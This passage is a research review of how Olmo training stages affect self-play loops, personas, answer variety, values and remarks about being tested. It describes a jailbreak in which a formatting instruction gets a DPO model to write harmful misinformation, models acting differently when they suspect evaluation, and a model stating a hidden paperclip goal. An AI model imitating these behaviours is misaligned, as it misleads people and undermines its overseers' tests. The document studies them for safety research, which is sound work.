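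A high ratio can also have other causes. The files contain labels as well as messages, and the labels inflate the ratio when the messages are very short, as in the zen exchanges. The runs that paired two different models all have ratios between 3 and 4, while all but one of the others are above 9. Copies of one model may well repeat each other more, but with a gap this clean, the files probably store the two kinds of run differently. Comparisons between Olmo checkpoints are safer because all of those runs are self-play. None of them covers RL steps 50, 500 or 2,300, so the list can't confirm the shift from rich topics to zen.

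### Are loops a return to the base model?

The MATS researcher theorised that the loops occur because two assistants talking to each other soon produce text unlike anything in their post-training data. In this account, they then gradually lose their assistant habits and return to the repetitive behaviour of their base model. The early SFT checkpoints repeated short strings of tokens, which looked to the researcher like base-model behaviour. Conversations became more coherent as training continued.

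Base models do loop. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 2 13B, with no prompts or chat format. Each model read the other's latest text and added up to 50 tokens. The 50 conversations began with sentences from novels, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and GPT-4o, and 35 of them fell into repetition within 25 turns. At that rate, the chance that five conversations would all loop is about one in six, so the result for SFT step 6,000 is consistent with base-model behaviour.

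The content of the loops differs between checkpoints, however. In one of the base-model conversations, a passage about railway stations at night turned into a list of local shops the writer liked to visit. Olmo's SFT copies repeated offers of help, and the finished model promised to always be there. The tendency to repeat may come from the base model, but these offers and promises are typical of an assistant.

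A return to the base model should also be easiest early in SFT, when the model has changed least. The two passes through the 32B checkpoints fit this, with the most looping at step 1,000. The 7B Think model's compression ratio instead rose from 22 at SFT step 1,000 to 25, 39, 31, 57 and finally 46 at step 43,000. This trend is rough, with one run per step, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

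SFT can also cause loops directly. *DeLoop* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on Qwen3-8B, that tends to repeat the same action. Preference tuning on pairs drawn from the agent's own repeated actions lowered its loop rate to 6.5%. SFT on examples of solved problems then raised it to 29.7%, and a further round of DPO cut it to 2.3%. In another comparison, adding a likelihood term to DPO also raised the loop rate, from 6.1% to 27.0%.

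Neither pretraining nor SFT penalises a model for repeating itself in its own output, whereas DPO compares whole responses. This could explain why Olmo looped less after DPO, even though its preference data did not specifically target repetition. The rejected responses for Think came from a very small model, and such models tend to repeat themselves, so the preference pairs may have incidentally taught Olmo to avoid repetition.

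*Jais 3* (2026), which documents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports how often single responses looped after each training stage. In its 375-billion-weight model, the rate was 5.4% after SFT, 1.9% after a stage designed to remove loops, and 0.8% after RL. Copies of Olmo's step-2,300 checkpoint fell into slow exchanges that a test on single responses might not detect, although Olmo's long RL run should have kept reducing loops if scoring whole outputs removes them in general.

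Looping may depend on the training data as well as the objective. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training examples often backtrack and reconsider. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data contains many such examples, and Instruct inherits their effects. Loops at the SFT stage of both lineages could therefore come from the same reasoning data.

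*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers a way to test the theory directly. It compares the entropy of Olmo 3 32B checkpoints' next-token predictions on their own text and on text from other models. Entropy is near zero when a model puts almost all the probability on one token, and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. The base model showed essentially no difference. After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turns. After DPO, the difference also appeared in the user's turns and in plain text, and RL widened it.

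In self-play, each copy normally receives its partner's messages as user turns, and those messages come from the same weights. From DPO onwards, the whole conversation therefore reads like the model's own text, which should make each reply more predictable. This might help explain the zen exchanges late in RL, but it can't be the main cause of the loops at SFT, because they eased at DPO, when the effect spread to user turns.

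If a looping copy has really returned to base-model behaviour, this difference should disappear as the conversation goes on, and the copy's predictions for the transcript should become more like the base model's. Public Olmo weights allow both measurements. The scored conversations include no Olmo base model, and running one in a plain transcript would provide the missing baseline.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that a base model's entropy falls as it reads its own text when that text is sampled at a low temperature, but stays roughly flat at a temperature of 1. The same checkpoint may therefore loop at one temperature and wander at another, so comparisons between training stages should use several temperatures.

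### Seven models in debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied attractors more systematically, though only in finished models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, from zoos to the death penalty. One agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, and each was given reasons for its side. They ran both self-play and mixed play, in which the two agents were different models, with 17 pairings in all.

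Ko and Geiping tracked where each conversation ended up by turning every message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracting the average for that topic. The result reflects how a model talks more than what it talks about. In self-play, the models began in the same region and moved apart over the 20 turns, each towards its own endpoints. The pattern held when the agents had no assigned side, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

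One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between model $A$'s endpoints and those of its nearest rival $B$ by the spread of $A$'s own endpoints, and treat a value above one as a sign of separation. But that average equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the spread of both sets, so the score is

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W_B}{W_A}$$

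where $\mu$ is the centre of a model's endpoints and $W$ is their spread. It exceeds one even if the two sets sit on top of each other. A separate clustering score, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.07 when they grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. A model's endpoints are therefore recognisably its own, but they form broad regions that overlap a good deal.

For mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far a partner moved each model. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the self-play endpoints of models $A$ and $B$ on a topic, and $m_A$ the endpoint of $A$ when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

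$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means that $A$ ended at its usual place on the line between the two endpoints, and 1 means that it reached its partner's usual place. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano moved 0.59. When those two debated, Nemotron moved 0.54 further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards Nemotron. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it debated only one partner, another OpenAI model.

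These values probably overstate the influence of partners. The self-play endpoint $s_A$ appears in both parts of the numerator, so random variation in where self-play ends produces a positive pull even if the partner has no effect. Repeating each self-play debate and computing $\alpha$ from the repeats would show how large this false pull is.

The style of the messages, as scored by another language model, gives better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 most strongly drew their partners into flattery. Agents also became friendlier during the debates, with average agreement rising from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. These agents had been told to disagree, which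 makes it less surprising that the Olmo copies, which had no disagreement to begin with, exchanged endless farewells.

### Mixing checkpoints in one society

Ko and Geiping's results suggest that a group mixing checkpoints, like the SFT and DPO agents in the earlier myth example, would not behave like the average of its members. Suppose copies of an SFT checkpoint fall into loops while copies of its DPO successor tell stories. If the SFT agents are harder to influence, which is plausible for agents that repeat themselves whatever they read, a single one could fill a shared text store with repeats of one paragraph. If the DPO agents are harder to influence, a single one could keep the others out of loops. Knowing the proportion of each checkpoint in the group would not be enough to predict the outcome.

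Neighbouring checkpoints share their pretraining, so they may influence each other differently from the way models from different companies do. Groups of three or more agents could also behave differently from pairs.

In the MATS study, the most inventive exchange quoted was between two finished models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They made up a colour called "synchroil", the colour of two AIs recognising each other, then wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a rite. The exchange resembles the spiritual talk that Anthropic has reported between copies of Claude. Claude eventually remarked that the pair were going round in circles, and they finished by repeating that synchroil was at rest. They had also written a prompt to pass the idea on to other models, but the conversation had no third agent to read it.

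## Personas, values and variety in single models, stage by stage

Agents bring to a group whatever they already do alone, so a theme that two copies share may have been in the model before they interacted. According to one widely held account, pretraining gives a model a large cast of characters, and post-training picks one of them to be the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing from Anthropic, set out this account and the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim the idea as their own, since several earlier authors had proposed versions of it. Studies of the released Olmo and Apertus checkpoints can now test parts of it stage by stage.

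### The persona selection model

To predict the next words of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to predict what the people in it will say and do. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue the story sensibly only if it represents what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues use "personas" to mean the characters a model can simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

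The account makes predictions about what a model learns from a training example. If post-training rewards a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the question to ask is what sort of character would give that response. In the strictest version, training works like an update of probabilities:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a probability of 95% for a careful Assistant and 5% for a malicious one, and that a careful character would slip a security hole into a program 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the probability would have stayed at 5%.

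Two experiments fit this pattern. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, and the effect goes away when the training prompts ask for the insecure code. In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

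Some of what assistants write about themselves also seems to come from pretraining. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They consider it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal. By the same logic, agents that invent a myth about machines would draw on stories about machines in the pretraining data, so the base model should already have the material.

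### Rival accounts and objections

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature (the "shoggoth" of the popular cartoon) that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals at all. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. In their example, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might switch, for that topic, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, so that the system misleads people although none of its characters does.

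A coin-flip test produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that post-trained models only predict text. The prompt, written in the user's voice, offered two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid, and broke off just before saying how a coin landed. The model completed the sentence with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. The effect held over 50 variants, while the base model usually gave each outcome about even odds. The result is compatible with both the shoggoth view, if the network has acquired preferences, and the operating-system view, if the Assistant's traits leak into text by other speakers.

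Another objection is that post-training may teach models new things instead of selecting from what they learned in pretraining. The evidence is mixed. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities that the base model lacked. Studies comparing internal features before and after chat training found that most carried over, and in one study under 1% were new. Marks and colleagues warn that carried-over features may be easier to interpret, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

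The account is also hard to refute, because it can explain unhumanlike behaviour as a flawed performance. When Claude Haiku 4.5 considered whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, began its answer by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this, perhaps correctly, to the model trying and failing to portray a consistent character. The account's clearest testable claims concern training data, for example that adding stories about admirable AI systems should change the finished assistant.

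One view they discuss is that a model may simulate a whole story as well as a character, so that a conversation follows a plot that none of its characters intends. This matters for agent societies because two copies that invent a covenant and then perform a rite might be following such a plot, and studying the Assistant's traits would then not explain their behaviour.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

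If pretraining supplies the characters, their traits should be detectable in a model's activations before post-training begins. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for each token, and a persona vector is a direction in them that corresponds to a trait. Moving the activations along that direction makes the trait more likely to appear in the model's text.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Earlier work had used system prompts to bring out a trait, but base models aren't trained to obey those, so the researchers described a character called Alex instead. Their procedure had four steps:

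1. Write five descriptions of an Alex who has the trait, and five of an Alex who has its opposite.
2. Have the checkpoint continue 20 situations, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", under each description.
3. Have another model, GPT-4.1 mini, score every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fall short on either.
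4. Average the activations over the remaining continuations of each kind and subtract.

The result is

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for continuations with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for the opposite. To test the vector, the researchers added it to the activations $h$ while the model wrote:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

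Here $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and $c$ is the strength of the push. Scaling by $\mu$ keeps the push comparable across checkpoints, since activations grow or shrink during training. The score is the rise in the trait on 20 new, neutral situations.

Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method needs a checkpoint that can already write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

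A vector taken from the first part of pretraining still pushed the finished Instruct model towards the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training adjusts existing traits rather than building them. The direction changed a good deal, though, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. This is a real but loose resemblance, since two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near 0. Cruelty for its own sake also became more common in the evil continuations as training went on.

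Apertus 8B gave similar results. Its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had working vectors, so its checkpoints can't be used to test whether the vectors form as early as in Olmo. Early directions persisted, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant.

These results support the first half of the persona selection model, but the effects were modest. For evil in the final base model, steering raised the average score from about 2 out of 100 to between 11 and 14, and scores varied so widely between answers that a minority of strongly affected ones may account for much of the gain. The vectors also depended on how the researchers elicited the trait. When they used dialogues or short stories instead of descriptions of Alex, the vectors all worked but had cosine similarities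 below 0.5 with one another, so there seem to be several directions for evil. A trait is also much less than a full character, and the researchers did not look for the traits that reports of agent culture mention most, such as a mystical or ceremonial style.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three finished models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions per role in each of five set-ups, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and leviathans to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary assistant voice lay close to the consultant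 end.

They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over all the roles. Steering a finished model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim another identity. When they steered harder, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen often claimed a human past, with a birthplace and years of experience.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training by taking it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave each base model openings such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 completions for each combination of opening and steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer that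 mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose. Both models' self-descriptions became friendlier. Gemma's also became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's less creative and less curious.

The direction therefore already separated helpful professionals from spiritual speakers in the base models. This does not show that it was already the main difference between characters. Lu and colleagues have some evidence that it was from Gemma, whose base model gave nearly the same main directions as the finished one. But they had the base model read role-play written by the finished model, so part of the match may come from the text.

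For the origin of quasi-religious themes, this suggests that a mystical voice is one of the nearest alternatives when a model stops sounding like an assistant, and that post-training moves the model away from that voice without removing it. Lu and colleagues compared only base and finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training causes this shift. Measuring the axis at each Olmo checkpoint would show whether the "zen" conversations late in Olmo's RL run arose because the model kept to the assistant persona less reliably or because the persona itself changed.

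### Variety at each stage

If post-training selects one character from many, a model's answers to the same prompt should become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, the Think and Instruct lineages and six versions of RL-Zero. They used 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested moral questions. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers, turned each into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between pairs. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the scores apply to final answers.

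The published losses are all relative to the base model. The table converts them to stage effects by comparing each checkpoint with its parent. Instruct's SFT checkpoint is therefore compared with Think's SFT checkpoint, from which its training started.

| Checkpoint | Share of the base model's variety kept | Change from parent, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 38% | −62 |
| Think DPO | 34% | −4 |
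| Think final | 38% | +4 |
| Instruct SFT | 62% | +24 |
| Instruct DPO | 39% | −23 |
| Instruct final | 34% | −5 |
| RL-Zero, average of six | 93% | −7 |

Stated this way, SFT causes both the largest loss and the largest gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because only two teacher models wrote Think's SFT answers, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. But they count GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among those sources, even though Ai2 had replaced those models' answers. The number of teachers may therefore matter less than they suggest. Retraining an already narrowed model on any different data could also restore some variety.

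They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but variety didn't recover. Some of the variety lost from the base model was only variety in wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained on one set of coding problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

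Stories matter most for culture because they have no correct answer. On prompts for short fiction, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct kinds, and those of the finished models to about 2.6. The measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think model, so its stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied. A language model that compared stories side by side preferred the finished models' work to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A test for logical contradiction found that the stories still contradicted one another about events, so they were not copies.

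RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's variety in fiction, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories. Across tasks, the amount of variety kept depended somewhat on the type of reward. The version trained on precise instructions kept 99%, and the version trained on code kept 88%.

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation by Yang (2026), measures the narrowing token by token, as the number of continuations a model treats as plausible at each step. In aligned models this number is low from the start of an answer. It falls further as the text grows, but rises again when unfamiliar material is inserted into the context, in both base and aligned models. A group of identical copies might supply little unfamiliar material, while a mixed group or a changing environment would supply more.

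### Values and refusals

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measures which values Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses after each stage of post-training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

They then tested whether they could predict the changes at DPO from the preference data alone, without a training run. For each value, they had a direction in the model's activations, much like a persona vector. They ran the preference data through the model and measured how far the differences in activation pointed along each direction. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the real ones, where 1 would mean the method ordered all the changes correctly.

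Most of the change occurred because the model refused fewer requests after DPO, which lowers its score on safety values whatever else it has learned. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting refusal. Studies of cultural content could have the same problem. If agents' spiritual talk increases after a training stage, the stage may have taught spiritual talk, or it may only have made agents less likely to decline an odd request or end a conversation early. Counting refusals and measuring message lengths at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

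The prediction method could still be useful for studying culture. Before running any simulations, a researcher with a direction for a ceremonial style, for example, could use it to scan Ai2's preference pairs and estimate whether DPO would strengthen that style.

### Remarks about being tested

Models that reason in writing sometimes remark that a request looks like a test. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked this behaviour through the training of the 32B Think model. They collected eight answers to each of 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals. Another language model then flagged answers in which the Think model's reasoning considered whether it was being evaluated.

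At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the base model's readable reasoning contained such a remark. The habit was already common at the first SFT checkpoints, declined slightly over the rest of that stage and dropped sharply at DPO. During RL it rose again, by about 1.5 times on average between step 50 and step 2,300 and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts. This agrees with earlier work that found the remarks roughly twice as common in Olmo 3.1 Think as in Olmo 3 Think, which had the shorter RL run.

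The SFT data offers a simple explanation for the first rise. Bharadwaj and Kirk took 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data and checked the model-written responses for the same kind of remark:

| Response | Written by | Share that mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT target | DeepSeek R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred | Qwen 3 32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6% |

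SFT trained Olmo to imitate responses, a fifth of which contained the remark. The fall at DPO is harder to explain, because the preferred responses mention tests five times as often as the rejected ones, and DPO should favour whatever sets the preferred responses apart. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that moving towards the preferred responses lowers the rate because only 8% of them mention tests, well below the level SFT had produced. This is plausible but untested. The fall also shows that one feature of a stage's data may not be enough to predict the stage's effect. Bharadwaj and Kirk searched the datasets labelled for the 7B model but ran the tests on the 32B model. They could not do the same analysis for RL because Ai2 did not release the responses the model wrote during that stage.

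Remarks about being tested may not change much else. Earlier work had found that models refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in answers that mention a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same question with and without the remark, so that differences between questions would not affect the result. The gap in refusals swung widely during both SFT and RL, and it seemed to grow over RL, though not steadily.

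### What a model represents and what it answers

The base model's reasoning almost never mentioned tests, yet Heidari and colleagues, cited by Laubrock, found that a base model's activations already distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that SFT amplifies the distinction. A model can therefore represent something long before its output mentions it. Laubrock measured this gap between representation and output directly in six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their finished versions.

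His main test was whether a German text had a human or an AI author. The material included 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. To measure what a model represents, he trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. To measure what it answers, he compared the probabilities it gave to "human" and "AI" as the next word. He scored both with $d'$, which is zero for guessing, positive when the AI texts score as more AI-like than the human ones, and negative when the order is reversed.

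The probes and a program that only counted words could both tell the texts apart well. The models' answers could not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average, enough to take a model from guessing (50%) to giving the AI text the higher AI score in only about 40% of pairs. In the two models with stage-wise checkpoints, swapping layers between checkpoints traced the drop at SFT to the early layers.

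Post-training had the opposite effect on a second test, in which models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. In both tests, the information was present before post-training, and post-training changed how the model used it.

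Small amounts of data could set the direction of the change. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments on news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The model's answers improved on the newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on the chat messages. A few thousand examples in a dataset of millions might likewise decide whether agents express a theme that the model has represented since pretraining, and the effect might differ between settings.

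Authorship judgments also matter for groups, because agents in a society read one another's text. In a pilot test, none of four commercial models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the messages, recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own, respectively. Agents may well treat one another's posts as human-written unless prompted otherwise.

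### Where the studies agree and clash

The measures differ, as do the models. Variety stands out because the two lineages move in opposite directions at SFT.

| What the researchers measured | Model | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of evil and sycophantic vectors | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Mostly up | Down | Slightly down |
| Variety of answers | Olmo 3 7B Think | Down 62 | Down 4 | Up 4 |
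| Variety of answers | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Up 24 | Down 23 | Down 5 |
| Safety-related values | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Up | Down | – |
| Remarks about being tested | Olmo 3 32B Think | Up | Sharply down | Up |
| Authorship judgments | Two models with stage checkpoints | Down | – | – |

SFT changes every measure in the table, and DPO lowers every measure that the researchers tracked through it. Refusals and remarks about tests both rise at SFT and fall at DPO, and the two patterns may reflect a single change. Models that mention a test refuse more often, and the teacher whose safety responses Olmo imitated at SFT often mentioned tests. But the two findings come from models of different lineages and sizes, so the connection needs a direct check. Most of the average loss in the cooperation games also came at SFT.

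The findings conflict most clearly on safety. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil vector had less effect after DPO, which they credit to preference data that discourages harmful content. Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values fell at the same stage of the same Olmo lineage. Both can be true because the first study measured how far an artificial push moves the model towards cruelty, while the second mostly measured how often the model refuses. A model can refuse less and still be harder to push into malice.

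The evil persona vector had more effect on the SFT model than on the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but they extracted every vector in this test from the pretraining run, so that can't explain the difference. The difference may come from the format, since they ran the post-trained models in chat format and the base model in plain text.

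RL has little effect on variety and persona vectors but a considerable effect on remarks about tests. This difference could arise because the RL run at 32B was longer, or because nobody has measured all these traits on one model.

The agreement among the Olmo studies is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because they use the same few checkpoints and overlapping data. If Ai2's preference pairs discourage refusals and remarks about tests, every study of Olmo 3 will find a drop in both at DPO, but models trained on other pairs may show no drop. Ai2 also released only one DPO checkpoint for each model, so researchers cannot see how much the results would vary within that stage.

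### Why a trait in one copy need not spread

A tendency in single copies and its spread through a group depend on different quantities. Suppose that $m$ other agents read what an agent writes, and that each takes up the trait with probability $q$. One agent with the trait then passes it on to

$$R = mq$$

others on average. When $R$ is well below 1 the trait tends to die out, and when it is well above 1 it tends to spread. The formula is rough for small groups, but it shows why the rate in a lone copy isn't enough.

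In this invented example, a group has five agents, and each agent has four readers. Copies show trait A on their own in 60% of runs, but a reader adopts it only 5% of the time, so $R$ is 0.2. At least one member will show trait A in 99% of groups, but hardly anyone will have learned it from another member. Copies show trait B on their own in 5% of runs, but half of all readers adopt it, so $R$ is 2. Trait B will appear in about 23% of groups, and in those it will usually spread to most members. Only trait B is cultural content, but a survey of single models would rank it far below trait A.

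Low variety makes chance agreement easy to mistake for transmission. If the finished Olmo models have about 2.6 equally common kinds of story and the base model has 6.9, two copies that never communicate will choose the same kind about 38% of the time with the finished models and 14% with the base model. Three copies will all agree about 15% and 2% of the time. These figures are approximate because the effective number of kinds isn't a count of distinct categories. Even without transmission, though, a group on a post-trained checkpoint will seem to have a shared mythology more often than a group on the base model. The isolated-copies baseline described earlier shows how much of the agreement arises without transmission.

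Some traits can't spread through reading because other agents never see them. Olmo's remarks about tests appear in its written reasoning, but agents often receive only the final message, as in the self-play conversations between Olmo copies. An agent that suspects a test may still act differently, for example by refusing, and others may respond to the refusal without sharing the suspicion.

Partners can also cancel a trait. Lu and colleagues tracked the Assistant Axis through conversations of up to 15 turns in which one model played a user and another the assistant. Models stayed near the assistant end while discussing code or editing text, and moved away from it when discussing emotional distress or the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next.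 The model's position therefore depended far more on what its partner had just said than on its own previous position. An agent inclined to mysticism might return to its ordinary voice as soon as another agent asks for a checklist.

Conversely, a trait that is rare in single copies could become common in a group. The messages that moved models furthest from the assistant end included demands to reflect on their own processes and to describe what their experience is like. Users seldom send such messages, but agents with nothing to do may send them to one another, with each reply prompting the next. Single-model tests of a checkpoint would not reveal this, because they don't include the messages that bring out the trait.

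A method from Lu and colleagues could test this directly. They kept activations from falling below a typical value along the Assistant Axis, which cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four standard benchmarks. Applying the same limit to every agent in half of a society's runs, at each checkpoint, would show whether its myths depend on agents drifting away from the assistant persona. If the myths persisted under the limit, they would be coming from the assistant persona itself.

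## Retraining with changed data

Finding that a behaviour appears at a particular training stage narrows the search to that stage's data, but this can still leave many examples, such as the 378,341 response pairs in OLMo 2's preference set. A group's new habit might come from a few hundred of these pairs or from a slight bias across all of them. It might also come from none of them, if the stage only made agents better at following one another's messages.

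Inspecting the training data for likely causes of a behaviour can mislead. Olmo 3's remarks about being tested became rarer during DPO, although the preferred responses contained more of them than the rejected ones. A stronger test is to change the suspected data, retrain from the same starting checkpoint and see whether the behaviour changes. This requires the data, the training code and the starting checkpoint, and Ai2 publishes all three.

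### Tracing a jailbreak to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran this test on OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refuses harmful requests, but the DPO checkpoint sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless formatting instruction. It complied in 95% of attempts when asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, and always refused without the word limit. Across 120 prompts of this form from real users, with 100 answers to each, about 7.6% of its answers were harmful.

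The researchers traced the behaviour to its data in four steps:

1. They generated 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They fed each prompt to the SFT checkpoint twice, once followed by the harmful answer and once by the refusal. As in the persona-vector work, they averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted.
2. They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one.
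3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's direction and the average of the 150 behaviour directions.
4. They removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint, and compared the result with a rerun on the original data.

Adding the average behaviour direction to the SFT model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29%, but had little effect when the prompt lacked a formatting instruction. The direction therefore seems to capture this behaviour, not harmfulness in general.

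Most of the highest-ranked pairs involved requests for crude comedy about real people or television characters, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs favoured refusal, including one where the request was for a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. The dataset therefore pushed the model towards both complying and refusing, which is unsurprising given how Ai2 built it. For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from several of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best became the accepted response, and one of the others was chosen at random as the rejected response.

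| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the source models | 1.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%, which is good evidence that those pairs helped cause it. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%, which gives a rough idea of how much the rate varies by chance between training runs.

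The 78% cut from swapping labels is harder to interpret, because swapping labels on random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third, perhaps because wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches. Both kinds of swap also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5 to about 68, whereas removing pairs did not lower it.

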